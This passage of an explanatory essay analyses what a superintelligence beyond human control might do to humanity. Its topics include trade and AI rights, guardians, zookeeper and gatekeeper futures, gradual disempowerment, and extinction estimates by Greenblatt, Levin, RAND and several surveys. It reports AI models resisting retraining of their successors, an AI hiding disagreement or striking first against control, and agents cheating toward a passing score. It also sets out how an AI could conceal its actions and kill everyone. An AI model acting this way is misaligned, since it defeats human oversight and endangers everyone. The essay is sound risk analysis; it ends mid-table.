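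The simulators must also have enough resources to make keeping people alive worthwhile for the superintelligence. Soares suspects that whether humanity solves alignment is already largely settled, so very few possible histories starting from today would turn out differently. If success required 75 coin tosses all to land heads, the chance would be about 1 in 38 sextillion, and the survivors would have hardly a single star to offer on behalf of everyone else. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad. He adds that the simulators could come from a history that split from ours 200 years ago. Soares replies that such people would have a huge number of other lost populations to rescue and little to spare for this one.

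A commenter on Matolcsi's post pointed out another problem. An AI that had conquered the universe could also run simulations, and reward young AIs for being ruthless. Matolcsi answers that running the simulations takes few resources, but providing the rewards takes many. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, but an AI that only wanted more planets would have no reason to offer rewards as large.

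Another commenter doubted that survivors would keep the promise, and compared them to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on comics. This seems right for some people, and the plan doesn't need everyone to keep the promise.

The harder problem is getting the AI to make the deal and keep it. It has to take the simulation argument seriously enough to give up a planet it can see in exchange for ten it can't, and Matolcsi admits that it might refuse. It also has to bind itself and all its successors permanently, early in its existence. It might be unable to do that if Totschnig is right that a superintelligence may revise even its final goals.

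Promising the AI planets also wouldn't protect many people during the takeover itself. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed. But the AI might be racing rivals for the whole universe, and if bombing the United States improved its chances of winning, losing a few planets wouldn't stop it.

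## How else might a superintelligence relate to humans?

A superintelligence that spared people could rule them, trade with them, keep a few of them in captivity or ignore them. The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly summarizes each. In five of them, either there is no superintelligence or people keep it confined. In the other seven, a superintelligence exists outside human control, and humanity dies out in two of those and survives in five.

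Nobody has shown that Tegmark's scenarios are equally likely, and he isn't making a forecast, so human survival in five of the seven doesn't mean the odds of survival are five in seven. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, he says he doesn't like it when people ask what will happen. He has invited people to vote online for the future they would prefer. But if people had lost control of a superintelligence, their vote wouldn't decide which future they got. Each arrangement would need an AI with suitable goals, and something to stop the arrangement from breaking down later.

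### Peace between rivals

Totschnig, who argues that an AI might revise its final goals, also thinks that superintelligence poses a political problem of how to live in peace with another intelligent agent when each side can hurt the other. In his view, most writers on superintelligence mistake this for a technological problem of how to control what the machine does. He warns that attempts at control might cause the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. If people shut down or rewrite every AI that disagrees with them, an AI that disagrees has a reason to hide its disagreement or strike first.

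Current models provide some evidence for both sides. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models resisted an apparent attempt to train ethical refusals out of their successors. But Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown once its instructions made clear that shutdown took priority, so models don't always resist attempts at control.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to study relations between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability or somewhat beyond, whose goals differ from their developers'. Under current law, such a system is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, and the AI has good reason to resist. The police and the government would side with the developer, so the AI has to regard people in general as a threat.

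In the model, each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own projects. The human payoff comes first in each cell:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans ignore AI** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI ignores humans, they get 5,000 by attacking it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It depends only on the order of the payoffs, which reflects Salib and Goldstein's assumptions that the winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of what both sides want,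 and that it is better to attack than to have to defend.

The AI would have little reason to believe a promise that people would never delete it, because keeping the promise would be expensive for them and they could withdraw it at any time. A peace treaty would be no better, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring lawsuits, as corporations already can. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time to use as it likes. In their model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep making deals indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than a successful surprise attack would have brought. This can work even if the AI doesn't like people, as long as it wants something that it can buy.

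Trust still matters, because if one side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that a law granting these rights would show the AI that people mean to trade. They would not give it every right that humans have, because rights to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private could upset the balance between the two sides.

The model leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean peace needs more deals to pay off. But if the value each side placed on a deal fell by more than 0.06% from one deal to the next, no number of deals would add up to 5,000. With one deal a day, that is a discount of about 20% a year, so a fairly patient AI would still prefer to trade.

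A more serious weakness is that an attack ends the game. The winner gets a single payoff of 5,000, whereas a real conqueror could keep using what it had seized. The AI's choice would then depend on whether it gained more from dealing with people than from taking over the land, energy and computers they use.

### What people could sell

People could at first sell resources to AI, but they would eventually run out. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade can keep the peace in the long run only if human work stays valuable to AI. They think it might, even if AI becomes better than people at every task.

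Their argument relies on comparative advantage, which is the ability to do something while giving up less than others would. In their example, a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Her accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is twice as fast, but doing her own taxes would cost her $500 in lost legal work, so she hires the accountant.

Something similar could happen with an AI that is short of computer chips. Suppose a repair in its data centre would take an hour of computing that it could otherwise spend on research worth $1,000 to it. A human technician needs ten hours but charges $500, so the AI saves $500 by hiring her. If the AI became more intelligent, her position could improve, because an hour of its research would be worth more. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many,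 so it would always have a better use for its chips than looking after its servers. It might pay people generously to look after them, perhaps in medical discoveries, and those people could become very rich.

But comparative advantage only explains why two parties who already have enough to live on both gain from trading. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on what she earns. The technician needs food, a home and heating, all of which take up land and energy. Suppose the AI could use the same land and energy to do $200 worth of research in the time she takes to make the repair. Her work saves it $1,000 of research, so it is better off with her alive. Now suppose new technology raises the $200 to $3,000. The AI would gain more by taking her land and making the repair itself. If she were a tenant, it wouldn't even need force, because she would have to outbid $3,000 to keep her home and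 the AI would pay at most $1,000 for the repair.

Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger. They write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a powerful AI would instead invent fusion reactors, after which its main shortage might be of chips, which people don't need to survive. However, making more chips takes land, materials and energy, so a shortage of chips could soon become a shortage of things people do need. Abundant fusion power would also add to the waste heat that could make Earth uninhabitable.

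Something similar has already happened to horses. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plough as well as before, but once farmers had tractors, that work was no longer worth the land needed to grow the horses' feed.

The comparison with horses is imperfect because people, unlike horses, can own land. Landowners could rent some of it to the AI and live comfortably even if nobody wanted their labour. Their safety would then depend more on property rights, which somebody would have to enforce, than on any skill they had to sell.

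### Bargaining with something far stronger

Enforcement is easiest when both sides can do damage. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, humans and AI compete for a fixed stock of resources. War would destroy 20% of it, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 40% of the original stock from fighting, and would prefer any peaceful division that gives it more.

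By the same reasoning, a side that is sure to lose a war can't bargain for more than the damage it could do. If the AI were certain to win a war that would destroy 20% of what is at stake, it could expect to end up with 80%, so people could bargain for at most 20%. If the war would destroy only 0.1%, they could bargain for at most 0.1%.

Even 0.1% could be far more than people need to survive. But the deal also has to last. If the AI expected that in a year it could win without any losses, it would have no selfish reason to keep the deal after that. People who foresaw this would have a reason to attack while they still could. Salib and Goldstein call this a "Thucydides Trap", after the historian who thought that Sparta's alarm at Athens's growing power had made war inevitable.

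Salib and Goldstein say that if an AI could defeat humanity at almost no risk, granting it rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." That claim goes further than their model does, because such an AI might spare people for some other reason, such as slight kindness. But their case for peace through trade doesn't apply to it. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to win so safely, since it would have to do so before people could destroy the things it wanted. That may be true, but a superintelligence that nobody can restrain is the AI most likely to have that much power. Totschnig's proposal has the same limit, because he also assumes that each side can hurt the other.

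So an agreement would be most useful before people lost control. It might still hold after the balance of power shifted to the AI, if the AI had come to value keeping its word as an end in itself. People would then be relying on the AI's character, as they would with a kind AI.

Other AI systems could also help enforce a bargain. In the scenario Tegmark calls "Libertarian Utopia", property rights allow humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences to live together in peace. AI systems that owned property might hesitate to rob people for fear of being robbed next. However, they could just as easily agree to protect only one another's property. In North America, for example, courts protected settlers' titles to land that the settlers' governments had taken from the people already living there.

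If human property remained secure, life might resemble a comfortable retirement in a country whose economy other people run. Humans could decide how to live and what to do with their own land, but they would have little influence over what happened elsewhere.

### Guardians

A guardian would protect people even if they had nothing to offer and couldn't fight back. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, proposed something like this in August 2025. He doubts that people could keep a more intelligent machine submissive, so he suggested giving it something like maternal instincts. He thinks a mother with her baby is the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

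This proposal is attractive because it could be stable without a balance of power. A mother who loves her child doesn't want to stop loving it, for the same reason Gandhi wouldn't take the pill that would make him a murderer. If a superintelligence cared about people from the start, it would have a motive to keep caring and to make sure its successors did too.

Natural selection gave human mothers this concern for their children, and nobody knows how to train anything as dependable into an AI. A mother will also usually put her own child ahead of a stranger's, so a superintelligence that felt maternal towards one company's customers or one country's citizens could be dangerous to everyone else.

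A baby's control is also limited. It can get its mother to feed it in the middle of the night, but it can't decide where the family lives. Parents constantly overrule small children for their own good. Children eventually grow up and make these decisions for themselves, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence. A caring superintelligence might hold back from overruling people, as good parents do when they let a teenager make mistakes.

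In Tegmark's "Benevolent Dictator" scenario, everyone knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In his "Protector God" scenario, the AI hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and it makes people happier only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in charge. That feeling could be an illusion if the AI arranged every important event. But if it stepped in only to prevent disasters, people would still make most of their own decisions.

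A guardian would need to know what was good for people, as well as want it for them. To address this, the economist Jakub Growiec asks what humanity as a whole is striving for. He uses Yudkowsky's idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they were better informed, thought more clearly and lived up to their own ideals. Growiec thinks there is probably a factual answer, but that nobody can ever know it completely, because people don't know what future technology will make possible. He thinks humanity can still get closer to it over time. For example, over the last few centuries people have learned what was wrong with ideals held in feudal times. A guardian that enforced today's ideals forever would end this process.

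Growiec also thinks that people generally try to control their surroundings as much as they can. He infers that humanity would want to command as much of the universe's matter and energy as possible, without being subordinate to anyone else. If he is right, even a perfect guardian that gave people health, safety and wealth would frustrate one of humanity's main wishes, because people would still be subordinate to it.

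His account may exaggerate how much people want control. Many willingly take orders at work, leave their treatment to a surgeon, or pay someone to manage their savings. But they usually expect to be able to change jobs, get a second opinion, or move their money. Someone who is content to follow a superintelligence's advice might still object strongly to being unable to dismiss it.

### Specimens and neighbours

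A superintelligence could want people to exist without caring how their lives went. In Tegmark's "Zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Such an AI might keep people because it is curious about the species that built it, or because it wants a living record of evolution.

Such an interest would protect far fewer people than it might seem to. Przewalski's horse, a wild horse from Central Asia, died out in the wild in the 1960s. The species survived in captivity, and all the horses alive today descend from about a dozen captured animals. Similarly, an AI that kept 10,000 of 8 billion people alive would prevent human extinction while letting 99.9999% of people die.

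A superintelligence that kept humans captive to study them might not do so forever. It could finish its research, or decide that detailed scans were as useful as living people and easier to store. For the captivity to last, the AI would have to value having real people around, and not just the information it could get from them. Even if the captives were well fed and free from disease, they would have no influence over their future.

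A superintelligence might leave people alone if it had modest goals. It might also do so if it could pursue its goals elsewhere and cared slightly about people or their planet, since indifference alone wouldn't protect Earth.

If a superintelligence left Earth, human life might continue much as before. People would still have their governments, conflicts and factories, so they could build another superintelligence. To prevent this without killing anyone, the first one would have to keep monitoring them.

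Tegmark's "Gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent anyone from creating another one, and it interferes in human affairs as little as that goal allows. People share the world with cyborgs and with helpful robots slightly less intelligent than humans. They can run their societies as they like, but the Gatekeeper permanently restricts technological progress. Someone who fears another superintelligence might find that restriction reasonable, but it might be intolerable to someone with a disease that a more advanced AI could have cured.

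The gatekeeper is stable because of its narrow goal and overwhelming power, so its developers would have to get the goal right the first time. It might ban ordinary computers if it defined "superintelligence" too broadly, or fail to stop what it was built to prevent if the definition were too narrow.

### Losing power without a takeover

People could also lose their influence without any AI wanting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The less obvious reason is that these systems have always needed human work and thought, so they have had to keep enough people alive, healthy and reasonably cooperative.

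AI could remove that need. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy is largely people producing things for one another. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their main source of income, and with it their influence over what companies produce. Companies that insist on close human oversight will probably lose business to faster ones that don't. Firms and individuals also have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes people even less competitive.

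Changes in the economy then affect politics. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens satisfied than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more people. AI could also give governments much greater influence over what their citizens believe. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even history's most brutal regimes depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A state run by machines might be able to neglect those needs and survive.

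This process doesn't require the AI systems to have any particular goal. Each could faithfully carry out its owner's instructions and still contribute to an outcome that hardly any owner wanted. Competition keeps the process going, because a company or country that stops replacing people may fall behind those that continue. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AI systems with their developers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome.

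They distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but command a shrinking share of the economy. Eventually, nearly all economic activity might serve purposes that mean nothing to humans. In absolute disempowerment, people can't get even basic necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

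The first can turn into the second. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AI systems control the other 10%. Human wealth grows by 3% a year and AI wealth by 30%. After twenty years people are 80% richer, which would look like success in most official statistics, but they own only 8% of the total. If the price of land has risen in line with total wealth, it has gone up about twentyfold, so people can afford less than a tenth as much land as before and might have nowhere to grow food, even if they have excellent medicine and entertainment.

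This calculation assumes that people don't share in the profits of AI, but they would if they owned the companies. They could also pass laws reserving farmland and water for human use. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such laws depend on political power, which people may be losing at the same time.

That reply is plausible but not decisive. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and gas and remains a democracy, so a government doesn't necessarily abandon its citizens when it has another source of money. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff the ministries and the army, jobs that AI could also fill.

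Another objection is that faithful AI assistants could warn people about what was happening and help them organise against it. But everyone would have to act on the warning together, because a company that saw where the process was heading might still go bankrupt if it alone stopped.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. But mass unemployment might lead voters to restrict AI, or cause enough unrest to disrupt the factories and power stations AI depends on. These interruptions could give people time to protect their position, but they would be much less likely once machines could maintain the factories and keep order by themselves.

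Kulveit and colleagues conclude that gradual disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". The mechanism they describe is a stronger reason to expect people to lose influence than to expect all of them to die. Even if the economy no longer needed people, some might survive on land that AI didn't use. Extinction would then require AI to keep expanding until it had taken all such land, or to make the whole planet uninhabitable.

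### Survival and a say in the future

The table sorts these arrangements by whether people survive and whether they keep a say in what happens to them.

| Relation to the superintelligence | Do people survive? | Do they keep a say in their future? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or trade, with secure rights | Yes | Yes, at least over their own affairs |
| AI leaves Earth alone | Yes, unless they destroy themselves | Yes, on Earth |
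| Gatekeeper | Yes | Over most things, but not advanced technology |
| Guardian that holds back | Yes | Over most things, while it allows them to |
| Guardian that rules | Yes | No |
| Zookeeper | A few of them | No |
| Relative disempowerment | Yes | Very little |
| Absolute disempowerment | Perhaps not | No |
| Conquest | No | No |
| Descendants | No | Possibly |

The last row shows that people could have a say in their future and still die out. In Tegmark's "Descendants" scenario, AI replaces humanity but gives it a graceful exit. People come to see the machines as proud parents see a child who will accomplish more than they did. If people really chose this, perhaps by having fewer children until there were none, humanity would die out without anyone being killed. But a superintelligence might be able to persuade people of almost anything, so their agreement wouldn't prove that the choice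 was theirs.

Having a say is also a matter of degree. Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that an AI could be "in power" as a democratic government is, with limits on what it can do, or it could have absolute power, which even North Korea's government lacks. How much power an AI has is a separate question from how it uses that power. Arrangements might also differ from place to place, especially if civilisation spread through space.

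In several rows of the table, people have a say only because the AI permits it. A guardian might hold elections and respect the results for centuries but still be able to cancel them at any time. Some political philosophers would say that people in this position are not free, just as a slave with a kind master is not free. Others would care more about how often the guardian interfered.

Many people would therefore regard some of these futures as catastrophes even though humanity survives. The zoo would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense, which doesn't require anyone to die. Anyone who thinks humanity's potential depends on directing its own future would also count relative disempowerment as one, however comfortable people were.

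Rule by a benevolent guardian would divide opinion more. Billions of people already live under governments that they can't vote out, and many of them are poor. A superintelligence that provided food, medicine and fair courts could greatly improve these people's lives, and they have little political power to lose. But human dictators grow old and die, which gives their subjects a chance of something better, whereas a superintelligence that ruled badly might stay in power indefinitely.

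## How likely is extinction if control is lost?

If people lose control of a superintelligence, it might keep them in a zoo, rule them as a benevolent dictator, or kill them. Many researchers have estimated the danger from AI, but very few of their estimates measure how likely everyone would be to die once control was lost, which is the question that divides Anna and Ben.

### Greenblatt's arithmetic

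Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, and the expected death toll would be about half of the people then alive. These estimates come from his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, which he describes as "pretty low-effort".

He doesn't count it as a takeover if AIs gain their power through deals with people that they go on to honour. He defines extinction as the takeover causing the death of every human within 300 years. Uploading people's minds counts as killing them only if it is done against their will. He doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out.

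Most of the 25% comes from industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a slight motive would fail to protect them, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. That gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. He then allows a 30% chance that the AIs care a good deal more than slightly, which would overcome most of these obstacles, so he lowers the failure rate from 20% to 15%. Some AIs might also not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

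Greenblatt adds a 4% chance of extinction because AIs actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. He adds another 5% for extinction caused by the takeover itself, in cases where expansion wouldn't kill everyone anyway. The three figures sum to 24%, or about 22% if they are independent and can overlap, and he rounds to 25%.

The other headline figure is an average across possible outcomes, not a prediction that half of humanity will die. He estimates that everyone dies in 25% of cases. In the remaining 75%, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds another 26 percentage points and brings the total to about 51%.

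### The input that matters most

Greenblatt doesn't explain why expansion would kill everyone in 15% of cases and only a large fraction in another 10%. However, 15% is also the chance he leaves for AIs having no motive at all to spare people, and he says that everyone would die in that case. If that is where his 15% comes from, and if the three causes are independent, it is easy to see what happens when one input changes:

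| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Chance of extinction given takeover |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Extinction from active motives is twice as likely (8%) | 26% |
| Extinction from the takeover itself is twice as likely (10%) | 27% |
| Everyone dies whenever a slight motive fails | 34% |
| A slight motive is 50% likely, not 85% | 54% |
| A slight motive is 10–15% likely | 86–91% |

The last row uses the estimate of a reader who commented on the notes. He accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Most of that came from possible dealings with aliens, and he gave only about 1% to preferences left over from training. Greenblatt and this reader could agree about factories, pandemics and the resources needed to keep people alive, and their estimates could still differ by more than 60 percentage points.

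Greenblatt defends this input least. He lists reasons why AIs might have a slight motive to spare humans, but writes that he ran out of time to discuss them in detail. Experiments on current models can show that training sometimes makes AI behave more kindly. They can't yet show whether a motive with a millionth of the weight of all others would survive in a superintelligence, so 85% and 15% are both guesses.

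His estimate also starts from takeover, a later stage than loss of control. If only half of all losses of control led to a takeover, his figures would imply about a 12% chance of extinction after loss of control, plus some risk from failed takeover attempts. The gap between loss of control and takeover might be small for a superintelligence that nobody could restrain, but it could be large for a weaker system that has copied itself across the internet.

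### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, a writer on AI, likes parts of Greenblatt's approach but expects outcomes to cluster at the extremes. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of the population and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and cases where a tiny fraction of humanity survives in something like a zoo. He says this implies that, if a superintelligence took over, the expected share of people killed would be about 89%.

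Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. Greenblatt imagines AIs whose industry might kill billions of people as a side effect while others survive. Levin thinks that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage or give it a reason to exterminate them. Billions would die without fighting back only if the AI cared enough about people to disempower them without violence, but not enough to avoid killing them as a side effect. Levin considers that combination unlikely.

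He also argues that societies tend to limit the damage from a disaster until their defences fail, and then the damage becomes much worse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic, but deaths can rise more than tenfold once the hospitals are full and the drug factories have closed. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the army is defeated. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers.

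These arguments make the middle outcomes less likely, but they don't show which extreme is more likely. Airlines know how often crashes kill everyone because they have records of many crashes, and no such records exist for superintelligence. Levin's point about resistance also works best while people can still do some harm. A superintelligence that had already made people powerless would have little reason to hunt them down for resisting, but they also couldn't stop it if its activities boiled the oceans.

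The 89% also depends on which cases count as takeovers. Levin doesn't show his calculation, but his figures fit if every case with more than 1% of people dying is a takeover, no other case is, and half of humanity dies on average in the middle group:

(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) = 33/37 ≈ 89%

If so, he has left out takeovers that kill almost nobody, such as rule by a benevolent guardian. If 10 of his 63 points belonged to such takeovers, expected fatalities would fall to 33/47, or about 70%. Greenblatt does include these takeovers, so the two men's disagreement is smaller than the gap between 50% and 89%.

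Another of Levin's reasons for pessimism is that a superintelligence might kill everyone even at great risk to itself. He thinks that when current models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona, and that a superintelligence might do something similar. Most analyses, including Greenblatt's, instead imagine an AI that weighs the resources needed to keep people alive against other uses of those resources. Amodei's account of a model that cheated and then turned destructive supports Levin. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been working fairly coherently towards a passing score, so a lapse of this kind is only one way for AI to go wrong.

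### Near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic than Greenblatt. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares says the danger is literally everyone dying, "like the last human drawing the last breath", and calls this the most likely outcome. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* notes that Yudkowsky won't soften his prediction with a percentage. El Louadi (2025), who disputes their book in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reads it as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Becoming obsolete is different from dying, and the book's title predicts death.

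The title is also conditional on somebody building a superintelligence, not on people losing control of it. If we ignore other routes to extinction, anyone who is 95% sure that building one would kill everyone must be at least 95% sure that people would lose control of it, and at least 95% sure that nobody would survive if they did. That leaves at most a 5% chance that anything, such as slight kindness, trade or an AI with modest goals, would save people after a loss of control. To match that with Greenblatt's other inputs unchanged, the chance of a slight motive to spare people would have to fall from 85% to about 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of slight care going wrong don't support a figure that low, since most of them leave somebody alive.

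Paul Christiano's more moderate guesses, published in 2023, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%, which implies that a takeover would kill most people about half the time. This ratio is rough because the figure for deaths covered only the ten years after people built powerful AI, while the figure for takeover had no such limit. Extinction would also require all humans to die, not just most, so his chance of extinction given takeover must have been lower than half.

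Christiano gave another 9% to most people dying for reasons other than a takeover, such as more destructive wars. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some way at 46%, more than twice the chance he gave to most people soon dying. He warned that these numbers were very rough and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

### Could an AI kill every human?

All these estimates assume that a superintelligence would be physically able to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a team that tested this assumption, and he describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, and then tried to disprove it. They examined only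 whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

One group of researchers concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

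Pandemics worried Vermeer's team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that engineered diseases could in principle kill nearly everyone they reached. But some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, and an AI would have to find another way to kill them.

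Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. The team found that an AI able to release enough of them unnoticed could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

So the team didn't confirm its hypothesis. Vermeer thinks extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need four things:

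- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to carry on after human society had collapsed.

Others doubt that an AI could even build a working biological weapon. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making one is like building with Lego without instructions, because everything has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. He says that if making a weapon were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

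These obstacles matter most to an AI that is still hiding from people. A superintelligence that had already taken over would control the laboratories and factories and would no longer need to deceive inspectors. If its machines could also maintain themselves, it would have everything on Vermeer's list except the objective. It could also act slowly. If 800,000 people survived a first attack, and machines then found and killed a tenth of the remaining survivors every year, nobody would be left after about 130 years without births, well within Greenblatt's 300. Births would delay extinction but probably not prevent it, because human populations rarely grow by more than 3 or 4% a year.

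But an AI would need a reason to keep hunting people for a century when they posed no threat to it. Vermeer's team says none of its scenarios could happen by accident. That is plausible for bombs and diseases, but the team didn't study the waste heat from a vastly larger industry, which could kill people without anyone intending it. The RAND analysis is therefore good evidence that a weak or hurried AI would fail to kill everyone. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence with full control of the planet, which would be limited mainly by its own goals.

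### What the surveys ask

Surveys of experts rarely separate extinction from loss of control. The best-known, a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, questioned 2,778 AI researchers. One version asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In a peer-reviewed paper on the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

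Two researchers could both correctly answer 5% while disagreeing completely about what would follow a takeover. One might be sure that AI will never kill anyone but think permanent disempowerment is 5% likely. The other might think extinction is 5% likely and that any AI powerful enough to disempower people would also kill them.

In an earlier edition, the median for this combined outcome was 5% when the question was about AI in general, but 10% when it was about humans failing to control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain the inconsistency, but the inconsistency suggests that the difference between 5% and 10% isn't very meaningful.

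Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that asking such questions encourages people to think of AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey used four wordings for questions about outcomes of this kind and gave each respondent two of them. The median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other. The similar medians suggest that the answers don't depend much on the exact wording, but they don't show that the answers would stay the same if the survey asked about extinction alone.

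Who is asked can affect the results more than how the question is worded. When researchers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard an adapted version of the question, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' figure. People who go to a talk on existential risk are presumably more worried than most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of experts may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

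In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave estimates from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Most of these people had already decided the risk was serious enough to work on. They also interpreted the question in different ways. One put extinction itself below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. Another wouldn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

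The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this ambiguity by asking about deaths. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's estimates, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed so rapidly that by 2030 it could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. A sudden extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so an expert who answers 10% shouldn't put the chance of sudden extinction any higher. But the estimates also cover people using AI to kill one another, and they don't show how likely a catastrophe would be if people lost control of AI.

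SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo News from October 2025 that asked 1,770 American adults about loss of control and destruction separately. In the survey, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought the same about AI destroying humanity. At least a tenth of respondents must therefore have expected loss of control but not destruction. Many others may well have treated the two as the same thing, since the percentages are so close, but the totals don't show how many people gave both answers.

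### What the numbers are worth

In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two more estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several estimates under the label "p(doom)", and notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control of society.

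| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time and conditions |
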